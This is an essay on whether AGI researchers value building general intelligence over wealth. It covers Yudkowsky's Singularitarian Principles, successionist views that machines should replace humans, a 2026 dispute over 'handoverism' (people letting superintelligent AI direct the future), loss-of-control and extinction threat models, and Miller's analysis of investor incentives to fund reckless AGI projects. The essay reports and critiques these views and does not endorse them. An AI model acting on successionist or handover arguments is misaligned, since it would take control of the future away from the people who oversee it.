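# Singularitarian Motives Among AGI Researchers: Building General Intelligence or Getting Rich

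## What is a singularitarian, and who counts as an AGI researcher?

Singularitarianism is the view that people can and should use technology to create an intelligence greater than their own, and that they should start now. Its followers look forward to the singularity, a predicted point at which greater-than-human intelligence changes the world faster than people can foresee. They usually expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can, to lead to superintelligence, a machine that greatly exceeds people at nearly all of them.

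AGI research has since become a well-paid profession. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, employ people who say that creating general intelligence matters more to them than getting rich. It is hard to judge whether they mean it without clear definitions of "singularitarian" and "AGI researcher". A person can expect the singularity without wanting it, want it without working toward it, or work on AGI for years without using the word "singularity".

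### Three uses of one word

The term "singularity" is older than the singularitarian movement. In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the 1950s saw accelerating technology as approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The earliest modern use in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction is from a 1983 magazine article by the novelist Vernor Vinge.

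Mark Plus coined the word "singularitarian". He belonged to the Extropians, a group of transhumanists, who think people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and death. Extropians liked to take new names, and a reporter for The Observer (1995) listed Plus's among the notable ones. In *Re: TRANSHUMANIST DEFINITIONS*, an emailed glossary, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) credited Plus with defining a singularitarian as "one who believes the concept of a Singularity" and dated this to 1991. That date rests on glossaries like this one, written about a decade later.

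Plus's definition required only belief, but Yudkowsky wanted people who would act. He later recalled, in words preserved by Alignment Forum editors, that he asked Plus for ownership of the word, got it, and defined it "to involve activism". Gordon Worley made the same distinction for newcomers in *Singularitarian FAQ*, where someone who advocates the singularity and works to produce it is a singularitarian, but someone who merely thinks it will occur may not be. Worley hoped to reach a reader who would help program the machine "rather than die a starving artist in some gutter".

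Kurzweil dropped the activism again, defining a singularitarian as anyone who understands the singularity and "has reflected on its implications for his or her own life". His own reflections covered his health, his inventions and his attitude to death, and he had first studied technology trends to time his products for the market. *The Singularity Wars* distinguishes three major meanings of "singularity". Yudkowsky favoured the "intelligence explosion", in which a machine keeps improving its own design, while Kurzweil put more weight on the exponential growth of technology as a whole.

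People still use the word loosely. *Singularitarianism*, a wiki entry by steven0461, Trenor and Kaj_Sotala on the forum LessWrong, notes that some apply it to anyone who predicts a singularity. It adds that Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps as a joke, that the old activists call themselves "Elder Singularitarians". Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* defines singularitarianism as just the belief that humans will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium term, which is very close to Plus's original definition. In Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, a writer with "singularitarian" on their business card uses the word for six opinions, none of which requires any action: AGI is possible, could arrive within a few decades, would change human existence fundamentally, would be very hard to control, could go terribly and could go wonderfully.

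In the activist sense, a singularitarian is someone who thinks the singularity is possible and desirable, and who acts to bring it about and make it go well. This sense is the useful one for a question about motives, because only people who act have to give anything up for the singularity.

### The Singularitarian Principles

*The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000; commentary revised 2001) lists nine principles. Yudkowsky treated four as part of the definition. The other five describe what he took most singularitarians to think, and a person could reject them and still count as a singularitarian.

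*Singularity*, the first item on the list, concerns what a person expects. Expectations ranged from rapid economic growth that ends poverty to the conversion of the whole planet into computers. Yudkowsky thought these differences should hardly affect how people divide their efforts, but he believed that imagining the Singularity changes people, because those who keep picturing a greater mind start to imitate it.

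*Activism* requires action as well as belief, so a singularitarian is someone "who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity". Yudkowsky graded this commitment at 25% for helping when an opportunity arises, 50% for looking for opportunities, and 80% for planning and creating them. *Ultratechnology* limits the term to a natural event that people bring about through technology. A singularitarian may have a religious motive as long as it doesn't influence the engineering.

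*Globalism* bears most directly on personal gain. "It's not that we demand altruism," Yudkowsky wrote. "You can be in it for the godhood", provided you believe that godhood is open to everyone else too. But he did require you to be "willing to share the fate of your fellow humans". Someone who thinks that the first team to develop AI will control the universe must be ready to let another singularitarian develop it first. Someone who hopes to be the first human mind running on a computer, and to leave everyone else behind, is in his terms a "posthumanist", not a singularitarian.

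He compared the word with "libertarian". A libertarian is someone who wants liberty for the whole society, even if their reasons are entirely selfish. Similarly, a person who expects the singularity to make them rich can be a singularitarian if they want everyone else to have it as well, so the label does not prove indifference to money.

Yudkowsky's own motives are clearer in the descriptive principles. *Apotheosis* is the hope of endless life and growth for every human being. He wrote here about wanting to permanently end all death, poverty and cruelty, and about living without the guilt that comfortable people ordinarily feel: "All you have to do is try to help save the world."

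*Solidarity* extends the argument to all of humanity. He argued that somebody will eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that the superintelligence should come first because an intelligent thing can at least have a conscience. Delay would condemn people now alive to die of old age, and the coercion needed to enforce it would push the research into secrecy. He suggested that humanity might share the goal even if a superintelligence were certain to exterminate everyone, himself included, since that seemed to him less pointless than dying in a war, a view few people who work on AI for the salary would endorse.

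Under *Intelligence*, Yudkowsky wrote that his ultimate reason was that he wanted a mind that could find the arguments he was missing. He thought earlier generations had got the deepest questions wrong because they had not yet thought of the relevant arguments, and he assumed his own generation was in the same position. He also wrote that respect for intelligence was a guard against becoming a "stupid fanatic".

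*Independence* makes the singularity a personal goal. A singularitarian would carry on even if all the others died, and no organisation or leader has authority over the rest. *Nonsuppression* forbids singularitarians from sabotaging or banning technologies they fear. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to cause a short, planet-wide war, but still opposed regulating it because he thought a ban would hand it to rogue states and that fear of one technology spreads to the next.

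The document is limited evidence about researchers. It describes what one young theorist hoped his allies would be like, before most of them had been offered money they could turn down, and he later listed it as "obsolete" on his website. Its lasting value is the test it gives under Globalism. He wrote that among people united by a goal, "your success counts as my success", and a researcher who doesn't care about money can still fail that test.

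### Where "AGI" came from

The founders of AI research wanted to build machines with general intelligence. According to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, researchers struggled to make progress toward that goal over the following decades, but did much better with programs for single jobs such as chess, medical diagnosis or forecasting. "AI" came to mean mostly these specialized programs. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* links the popularity of the newer term "AGI" to computer scientists who had grown frustrated with their field.

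One of them was Ben Goertzel. In about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he knew this title was too controversial. It implied that other people's AI was not real. He emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love it. Some years later he learned that Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in a 1997 article on future technology and its risks. Goertzel dates the book to 2005, and IBM says he popularised the term in 2007.

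Kurzweil already called roughly the same thing "strong AI". Goertzel and Pennachin rejected that name because its natural opposite, "weak AI", is insulting to people who have built, say, a very strong chess program, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for the idea that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. They also liked "general" because it recalls the *g* factor, the general intelligence that IQ tests aim to measure.

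Goertzel concedes that no real system will be totally general, so generality comes in degrees, and how much of it counts as AGI is a matter of opinion. Some prominent computer scientists have argued that large language models already qualify. Two colleagues who both say they are "building AGI" may therefore mean different things, one a more reliable version of current software and the other the last invention humans will need to make.

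### Four groups of people

Arguments about the motives of "AI researchers" tend to run four groups together.

People who call themselves singularitarians want greater-than-human intelligence to exist, but not all of them do research. Yudkowsky admitted in 2000 that activism might, for the moment, "consist simply of waiting for something to do", and he placed some hope in the new Singularity Institute.

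Other people work toward AGI without calling themselves singularitarians. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all have AGI as a primary goal, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence*, and a 2020 survey counted 72 active AGI projects in 37 countries. Some of the staff share the singularitarians' hopes, while others are there because they see AGI as the hardest engineering problem around or because the job is good.

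Safety researchers expect AGI and worry about what it will do. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky took the creation of a human-level or greater mind as the field's goal and then asked "whether the creation of this mind will benefit the world". He is both a singularitarian and a safety researcher, so the groups overlap. They still need separate treatment, because a safety researcher who turns down a fortune to slow AGI has made a sacrifice, but that isn't evidence of wanting to build AGI.

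Most AI researchers work on narrower things, such as medical images, translation or robot arms, and many of them give the singularity little thought. A survey of the whole profession can easily miss a few hundred people with unusual motives, because their answers barely change the average.

For judging motives, an AGI researcher is anyone whose technical work aims to build general intelligence or make it safe, whatever they call themselves. Working at a frontier lab is only a rough guide, since many people there do other work and joined for other reasons.

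### What "prefers AGI to wealth" would mean

The preference is too vague to check as a single claim. It breaks into five narrower claims, each with its own kind of evidence and rival explanations. Several involve equity (shares or similar stakes in a company), which employees usually earn over several years of work.

| Claim about the researcher | Evidence that would support it | What else could explain that evidence |
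|---|---|---|
| Would take lower pay for the work | Accepts less than a comparable job elsewhere offers | Expects equity to make up the difference; enjoys the work |
| Would refuse a larger offer elsewhere | Stays put after a firm bid | Has equity still to earn; likes colleagues; distrusts the bidder |
| Would keep working once rich | Continues in research after selling shares | Curiosity, habit, status, appetite for more |
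| Would give the money away | Completes large gifts, as opposed to pledging them | Cares more about another cause; wants a good name |
| Would give up equity if the mission required it | Forfeits shares in a dispute over how to build AGI | Is rich enough already; expects the shares to fall |

A researcher can pass some of these tests and fail others without contradiction. Someone who keeps a fortune to finance an AGI project fails the fourth test but may want AGI more than anybody. The second test is unreliable when the offer comes from another frontier lab, because a devoted singularitarian who finds the two labs equally promising could also take the higher pay. Moving there for more money shows a preference for wealth over AGI only if the researcher thinks the new employer is less likely to build it, or to build it well.

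The evidence comes in two forms, stated preference and revealed preference. Stated preference is what people say they want, for example in a survey or an interview. It can cover motives that no choice has yet tested, but a researcher can tell an employer or a journalist that money does not matter without giving anything up. Revealed preference is what people's choices show they want, given the options they had. If a researcher turns down $900,000 a year at a trading firm for $500,000 at a lab, and salary is the only money at stake, her choice shows that she values everything else about the lab job at $400,000 a year or more. Economists call such a gap a compensating wage differential, the pay that workers give up for a job they like better. But if the lab also gives her equity that she expects to be worth $600,000 a year, she has chosen the larger package and made no financial sacrifice.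 Even a real sacrifice shows only how much she values the whole job, including the colleagues and the prestige, and not how much of that value comes from working on AGI. And if a researcher never had the higher offer, working at the lab does not show that she would have turned it down.

Money can also be a means to AGI. Yudkowsky illustrated his principle of Independence with a story in which Alice, who has money, gives a million dollars to Bob, who has a plan, and Bob hires Carol, who has the skill, to write an AI. Yudkowsky says Alice is not Bob's patron and Carol is not really his employee, because she is "using Bob so she can spend more time writing AIs". He called the principle more a potential than an actuality, but the logic is sound. For people like these, a salary buys time to work on AI, and a fortune buys computers and staff. A founder who raises billions, or a researcher who bargains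 hard for pay, may therefore want AGI far more than wealth.

They look like people who want money for its own sake and find the mission a good way to raise it. The difference shows when more money would not help AGI, or would hinder it. Carol should turn down a higher salary for work that leaves her no time to write AIs, and Alice has no reason to hold out for a profit if the project no longer needs her million.

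## Why do some researchers rank creating general intelligence above other goals?

Researchers who put creating general intelligence ahead of everything else give five main reasons. Some want a tool that would solve the world's other problems, some want to escape death, and some want to find out what intelligence is. Others think machine minds would be good in themselves. Still others fear AGI and want careful people to build it before careless ones do. One person can hold several of these motives, but they lead to different attitudes to money. For example, someone waiting for a cure for ageing has more use for a private fortune than someone who only wants to understand the mind.

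### A tool that solves everything else

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, described the company's aim as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. The reasoning is that people cure diseases and design power stations by thinking, so a shortage of good thinking slows progress on most problems. A machine that thought as well as the best scientists could run day and night in thousands of copies. On this view, anyone who cares about cancer or clean energy should build that machine first. Axios' *AI optimists crowd out doubters at TED* (2024) reports Hassabis suggesting that science today sees a few limbs of the tree of knowledge and that AI could one day show "the entire tree".

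Hassabis's best evidence is AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. He and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. AlphaFold shows that AI can speed up science, but because it is a specialised program, it also shows that a researcher who mainly cares about disease can do a lot of good without general intelligence.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the longest version of the argument in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and guessed that it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He did not expect faster progress than that, and he rejected the idea of a singularity that transforms the world within days, because experiments take time, data are scarce, and laws and habits slow everything down. He also disliked how AI leaders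 talk about their mission "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024), he put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25% and said that otherwise things would go "really, really great".

People with this motive can treat money as a means to AGI, as Alice did in Yudkowsky's story. Axios noted that Amodei had already raised $7.3 billion for Anthropic. If AGI would end poverty, a dollar for computers may do more for the poor than a dollar for mosquito nets. A researcher who believes this can in good conscience keep every dollar in the project and give nothing to other causes, but the belief gives them no reason to spend more on themselves.

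### Escaping ageing and death

Kurzweil wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* that he regards disease and death at any age as "a calamity". He argues that ageing is a set of physical processes that people can in principle repair, and that the technology for doing so improves exponentially. He expects that medicine will at some point add more than a year of life expectancy every year, and that anyone who survives until then can live indefinitely. An earlier book, written with the physician Terry Grossman, is subtitled "Live Long Enough to Live Forever". He was taking about 250 pills a day at the time. His father had died at 58, and Kurzweil kept his papers in the hope that an AI could one day use them to recreate him.

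More than 60 million people die each year, or about 170,000 a day, so if AGI would end death, a researcher who brought it forward by one hour would save about 7,000 lives. By the same arithmetic, counting only people alive today, bringing AGI forward by a day is worthwhile only if it adds less than about one in 50,000 to the chance that AGI kills everyone.

The wish to escape death can also be a reason to get rich. Money pays for medical care and for cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival, while one researcher among thousands barely changes when AGI arrives. A purely selfish person who wanted to live forever would do better to get rich, stay healthy and let others do the research. The wish to escape death therefore explains a research career only in people who want others to escape it too, or who think their own contribution will be unusually large.

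### Wanting to know what intelligence is

Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, the study of how machines learn from reward. According to his profile in Amii's *Learning from experience*, he aims to find the "general computational principles underlying the heart of intelligence". He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people have tried to understand themselves for thousands of years, and that building intelligence would show them what "this essential part of humanness" is. He also said he was content to be out of step with his field for "perhaps decades", because he had occasionally been proved right.

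Legg, who had suggested the term "AGI" to Goertzel, worked on the same question with his doctoral supervisor, Marcus Hutter. In 2007 they defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. The sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate, with simpler ones given more weight. Nobody can calculate K in general, so nobody can use the formula to test a real machine exactly. The formula has no obvious commercial use, and people who work on such problems care more about finding an answer than making a product.

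Curiosity can also motivate researchers who fear the consequences of their work. In 2015 the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, why he continued research that he expected governments to misuse. Hinton replied that he could give the usual arguments, but that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

Curious people may prefer a job that lets them choose their problems to a better-paid one that doesn't. Curiosity explains long years of unfashionable work better than the other motives do, but it doesn't show that other people should rank AGI above other goals. It also ends once the problem is solved. The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has said that since he was about 15 he has wanted to build an AI smarter than himself and then retire. A researcher who was only curious would also be satisfied if a rival solved the problem and published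 the answer.

### Machines as our successors

Some researchers want machines to take over from people, a view now called successionism. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, called future robots our "mind children" in a 1988 book of that name. In a later book, *Robot*, he compared them to ordinary children, who carry on after their parents. He thought people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

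Hugo de Garis, who tried to build artificial brains in Japan, the United States and China, carried on even though he expected a war over godlike machines to kill billions of people. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted that "Cosmists", who want to build these machines, would fight "Terrans", who want to stop them. He sympathized mainly with the Cosmists. He wrote that the prospect of building such machines "fills me with a sense of religious awe", and he said that it drove him on despite the possible horrors.

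Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, has not published his views on this, so the evidence comes from people who heard him argue. The physicist Max Tegmark, who watched him debate Elon Musk at a party, reports that Page called digital life the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Musk says Page accused him of being a "speciesist" for favouring humans. Musk later helped to found a rival to Google's AI work, so he is not a neutral source, but Tegmark's account broadly agrees with his. Musk may since have moved closer to Page's view. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes him as saying it would be "a great success condition" for people, as a "biological bootloader", if superintelligence reached other stars.

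Sutton sets out the reasoning most fully. He gave Patel four steps:

1. No government or organisation can impose a single view on humanity about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession to AI, or to people whom AI has enhanced, is inevitable. To explain why people should welcome it, he takes "the point of view of the universe", from which designed beings are the fourth great stage, after stars, planets, and life. He says it is "our choice" whether to treat the machines as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to dread. In *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, he recommends "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* records his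 view that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical.

Patel accepted all four steps but questioned whether humans should take pride in their successors. He pointed out that Nazis were human, yet nobody would calmly hand power to a future generation of them, so kinship alone can't make a successor acceptable. Sutton answered that the present state of the world is "pretty bad", that most people control very little of it anyway, and that any change should be voluntary. That last condition is hard to reconcile with an inevitable succession, which nobody would be free to decline.

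Successionists have less reason to want personal wealth than anyone else in this debate, because the future they want may contain no people to spend it. But their view doesn't require them to give up wealth before then, and Page is one of the richest people alive.

### "Breaker of Dreams"

One of the most extreme early statements of this view is *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, which Yudkowsky (1998) posted to a mailing list at 18. He described reading Vinge's remark that history would reach a point where "extrapolation breaks down", and said his second thought was "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

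He had assumed that superintelligent "Powers" would be ethical and would therefore raise him to their level. By 1998 he still thought they would be ethical, but no longer thought this ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms". He accepted that his only reward might be a painful death for himself, the people he loved and the entire human race. He reasoned that all earlier generations had died and that some generation would eventually have to choose between the singularity and extinction, so he asked, "Why push it off, even if we could?"

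Yudkowsky said his dedication would hardly change if the probabilities behind these possibilities moved anywhere between 0% and 90%. He thought this made him a fairer judge of the arguments, since no conclusion could threaten his plans, but it also meant that almost no evidence could change those plans. He also left out the option of working on what kind of superintelligence people would get.

Yudkowsky later rejected all of this. In autobiographical essays published in 2008, he traced the error to his belief that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is right and do it. By then he thought that a machine's goals depend on how people build it, however intelligent it is, and that his younger self could have destroyed the world if he had known how to build one. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), including Yudkowsky, expect human extinction if researchers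 build superintelligence with anything like present methods. Like *The Singularitarian Principles*, the 1998 post is weak evidence about financial motives, but it shows that a person can sincerely rank the singularity above their own life, and his later reversal shows that a better argument can change such a person's mind.

### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, AI executives argued publicly about "handoverism", the idea that people survive but let a superintelligent AI direct their future. It is milder than succession. A man building AI at one of the big labs told the writer Teslo that handoverism was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed, and that it was better than everyone dying.

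Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, had already called such resignation to AI sidelining humans the "silent consensus". In an October lecture, reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people in the industry share "the intuition that it is inevitable", without agreeing that it is good. He despises this consensus. He published the lecture in November as an essay, *The Silent Consensus*, noting that the views were his own and not necessarily OpenAI's.

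On November 25, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and often should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She connected this view with Amodei's remarks. He said in February that people would want to hand decisions to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", and his 2024 essay sketched a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources. She also quoted him as saying that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

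His rivals had by then argued the opposite without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Mills quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, adds that Altman called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea".

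Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", using Altman's phrase. He distinguished this from letting AI finish a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and called his view on that "mixed". He thought people might need to limit how freely AI builds the next AI. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he accuses rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

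Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the denial consistent with Amodei's public record. But in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) thinks support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and says other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit.

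Most of what Amodei had said fits his distinction between governing and doing a task. An AI that distributes a society's resources fits it less easily, though he offered that only as one possibility and said the AI's judgments could derive from human values. Everyone involved also had commercial reasons to sound reassuring, since Anthropic had gone public the week before and OpenAI and Meta compete with it. The dispute is therefore weak evidence of what the executives want, though it better supports the claim that some people keep building AI even though they expect to lose control of the future.

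### Building it first because it is dangerous

Fear of AGI can be a reason to build it. In a 2011 interview, a year after co-founding DeepMind, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century. Researchers who reason this way argue that somebody will build AGI whatever any one group does, and that whoever builds it first will have the most influence over how it turns out. A group that believes it is more careful than its rivals therefore concludes that it should stay ahead of them and use the lead to make the technology safe.

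The writer Scott Alexander defended a version of this in autumn 2026. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his case against SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), the view that worried companies should stop and worried employees should quit even if nobody else does. Alexander would prefer a global pause but doubts it will happen. If it doesn't, he wants the companies that take the danger seriously to lead, and he thinks SURA would remove them from the race.

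Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, admires Alexander but was dismayed by the plan. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he compares it with an openly domineering plan from a technology entrepreneur. He says the two differ in tone, but both essentially claim that we are the good guys and so we should accelerate. Since every company can say this about itself, the argument can keep all of them racing.

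Some people in the field want outsiders to slow the AI race. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, says in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes. Others try to reduce the danger from inside. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, sees a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control in the very near term and does not think the industry is on track to make that risk acceptable. He joined OpenAI's nonprofit board to oversee safety because he thinks the company could reduce the risk significantly if it rises to the occasion.

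This is the hardest of the five motives to distinguish from greed. A group that must stay ahead needs investors, products, revenue and well-paid staff, and its members have a moral reason to keep jobs that also earn them equity. The test in Yudkowsky's principle of Globalism better separates the two motives here. Someone who builds AGI only to make it safe should be glad if an equally careful competitor takes the lead, and should support a binding limit on everyone, even if it lowers the value of their own shares.

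### Does AGI outrank every other goal?

The case for putting AGI first has to assume that people can build it soon enough to matter, that the researcher's own work makes a difference, and that the result will be good. A rough formula puts these together:

value of the work = f × (g × G − b × B)

Here f is the chance that AGI is feasible in time. G is the value of a good outcome, and g is how much the researcher's work raises the chance of it. B is the harm from a disaster, and b is how much the same work raises the chance of a disaster.

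Suppose f is one half, a good outcome would save 8 billion lives, and one researcher raises the chance of that outcome by one in a million. If the work adds no risk, it saves 4,000 lives on average. A donor who can save a life for $5,000 would have to give $20 million to save as many, so someone who accepts these numbers may find a salary unimportant. But if the work also adds one in a million to the chance that everyone dies, the benefit disappears.

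For decades, critics mostly doubted that AGI could be built. That objection is now much weaker, as Buterin illustrates by contrasting the chatbots of 2024 with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. He describes a more modest view that remains, that AI will for now be "only" as big as the industrial revolution. On this view, building AGI does not yet replace other goals, because people will still have to solve many problems themselves. Ball's lecture supports this view. According to The Harvard Crimson, he told his audience that if believers in the silent consensus had known five or ten years ago what AI could do today, they would have predicted far more joblessness than there is. Those who put AGI first can answer that AI is still improving, and Ball concedes that he may be wrong.

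Some researchers who say their work on AGI makes a difference also believe AGI is inevitable, but if it is, one more researcher hardly matters. Sutton partly accepts this, telling Patel that people should "work towards our own local goals" and not insist on how the whole future goes. The usual reply is that even a tiny share of an enormous effect is large, and that people in unusual positions, such as Christiano's, have a larger one.

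O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, objects to technology "prophets" who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep it safe. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argues that a company doesn't have to either race or drop out. It could stop its capability research, move the staff to safety and products, and resume if nobody else followed. Alexander's answer, that stopping hands the lead to careless rivals, is a much stronger objection to a permanent halt than to this plan.

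The strongest disagreement is over whether the outcome will be good. Bensinger and colleagues think current methods would probably lead to extinction, which would make most capable researchers' work harmful and the most gifted researchers the most dangerous. In Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025), scientists, policymakers and actors call for work on superintelligence to stop until someone proves it safe and controllable. Builders admit a serious chance of disaster, as Amodei does in the odds he gives, but think the benefits are worth the risk or that their own involvement lowers it. Successionists can say that extinction is no loss if something better follows, but most people would not call that a good outcome. Teslo thinks even the hopeful scenarios may leave people comfortable but powerless.

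Some objections would stand even if all three assumptions were true. Mowshowitz argues that building something that might kill everyone is wrong in itself, whatever the expected benefits, and that anyone doing it needs a very good reason not to stop. In his view, a researcher may want AGI above all else and still have no right to risk other people's lives for it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

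## Would money matter to someone who expects the singularity?

Most people save because they expect to need the money later, but a researcher who expects superintelligence within ten years can't take that for granted. Savings will be unnecessary if machines make everything cheap, and useless if they kill everyone. But if machines do all the paid work and people still own property, savings may be the main source of income and influence anyone has left. Researchers who share the same forecast can therefore care very little about money or be desperate for it, depending on which of these outcomes they expect.

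Gizmodo's *World's Richest Man Says Don't Bother Saving for Retirement* reports that Elon Musk told others that saving for retirement was pointless, declared "We're in the singularity", and predicted that by 2030 AI would be more intelligent than all humans combined. Members of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find the ways to help others that do the most good, disagree about saving. In *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, a discussion on the movement's forum, some see no point in saving for a distant retirement. Others want to save more than usual because they think the stock market has not yet allowed for AGI arriving soon, and that shares in AI and chip companies could therefore return a thousandfold.

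### A company whose success could destroy money

*Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business*, a chapter by the Smith College economist James Miller in the 2012 book *Singularity Hypotheses*, works out how this uncertainty would affect investors. Miller imagines a company trying to build AGI, with three possible outcomes. If it is "unsuccessful", the investors lose their money. If it achieves "riches", they become enormously wealthy. If it causes a "foom", Yudkowsky's word for a sudden intelligence explosion, money no longer has value because nothing is scarce, new rulers ignore old property rights, or everyone is dead.

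In a foom, a dollar invested in this company is worth no less than a dollar anywhere else, so a self-interested investor ignores that outcome and considers only how the company would do if money kept its value. Miller explained this in July 2013 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. In MIRI's *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*, he compares the investment to betting everything you own that an asteroid will miss the Earth, because you won't be around to pay if you lose.

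A formula shows how this can reward recklessness:

value of a dollar invested = V × R / (R + U)

R is the chance of riches, U is the chance that the company is unsuccessful, and V is what each dollar invested pays if riches arrive. The chance of a foom doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose V is $5 and an ordinary investment would return $1 per dollar. A cautious plan with a 10% chance of riches and a 90% chance of failure is worth 50 cents per dollar invested, so nobody funds it. A reckless plan has the same 10% chance of riches but turns two thirds of the failures into fooms, leaving a 30% chance of ordinary failure and a 60% chance of a foom. Investors value this plan at $1.25 per dollar invested and fund it, though it is no more likely to make them rich and may well kill them.

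The numbers are only illustrative, but Miller described a plan of this kind and called it "evil". His chapter warns that a company might deliberately make its software incompatible with a framework for friendly AGI. He concedes in a note that the company might adopt such a framework if doing so made ordinary failure less likely.

MIRI's interviewer, Luke Muehlhauser, asked why investors, who also want to stay alive, would fund something that might destroy everything. Miller replied with a story about a mine that probably holds a precious metal and may also hold a monster able to end civilization. If one investor refuses to fund the mine, somebody else will, and if nobody does, another company or country will eventually dig there. A selfish investor cares only about how much their own money adds to the danger, which is almost nothing. They bear the risk anyway, so they may as well share the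 profit. A researcher who fears AGI can reason the same way. If the company would otherwise hire someone else, she can take the salary and shares and tell herself that she has changed nothing.

In a comment published with Miller's chapter, the economist Robin Hanson accepted its logic but called its assumptions "quite extreme, and quite unlikely". Miller imagined a single public company building the whole system in one go, too fast for anyone to react. Hanson expected an industry of competing firms, each making small improvements to a small part of the product.

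Hanson also thought that a private firm was more likely than a public one to attempt an ambitious, risky AI project. Private firms made 54.5% of non-residential fixed investment in the United States in 2007, and they seemed 3.5 times more responsive than public firms to new investment opportunities. A controlling shareholder manages 83.2% of private firms, and Hanson expected such an owner to consider the outcomes in which money loses its value, because the owner's decisions affect how likely they are. Small investors can ignore those outcomes because their money hardly changes the odds. He concluded that people might prefer private firms to do this research if neglecting these outcomes is a problem.

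Hanson's point is about control, so a public company with a dominant founder should behave much like the private firm in his argument. He also assumes that the owner fears a foom, but a successionist owner might consider one carefully and decide to go ahead.

Miller conceded that his analysis is worthless to anyone who thinks a foom sufficiently unlikely, as Hanson did. In *Miller's Singularity Rising*, Hanson saw no good reason to believe that one human-level AI could become more powerful than the rest of the world within weeks. Bayesian Investor's *Singularity Hypotheses* (2013) raised a more practical doubt, that small investors would rarely understand a software project well enough to tell a possible foom from something that merely makes people rich, and that the company might keep the project quiet. The industry of 2026 has competing firms, as Hanson expected, but each frontier lab builds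 a whole general system rather than a small part of one. The labs have also been open about their aim.

### OpenAI's warning to investors

OpenAI told its investors that money might lose its importance. In a post about its new capped-profit company, OpenAI (2019) said that the paperwork for investors and employees began with notices in big purple boxes. Both groups had to agree that the mission came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".

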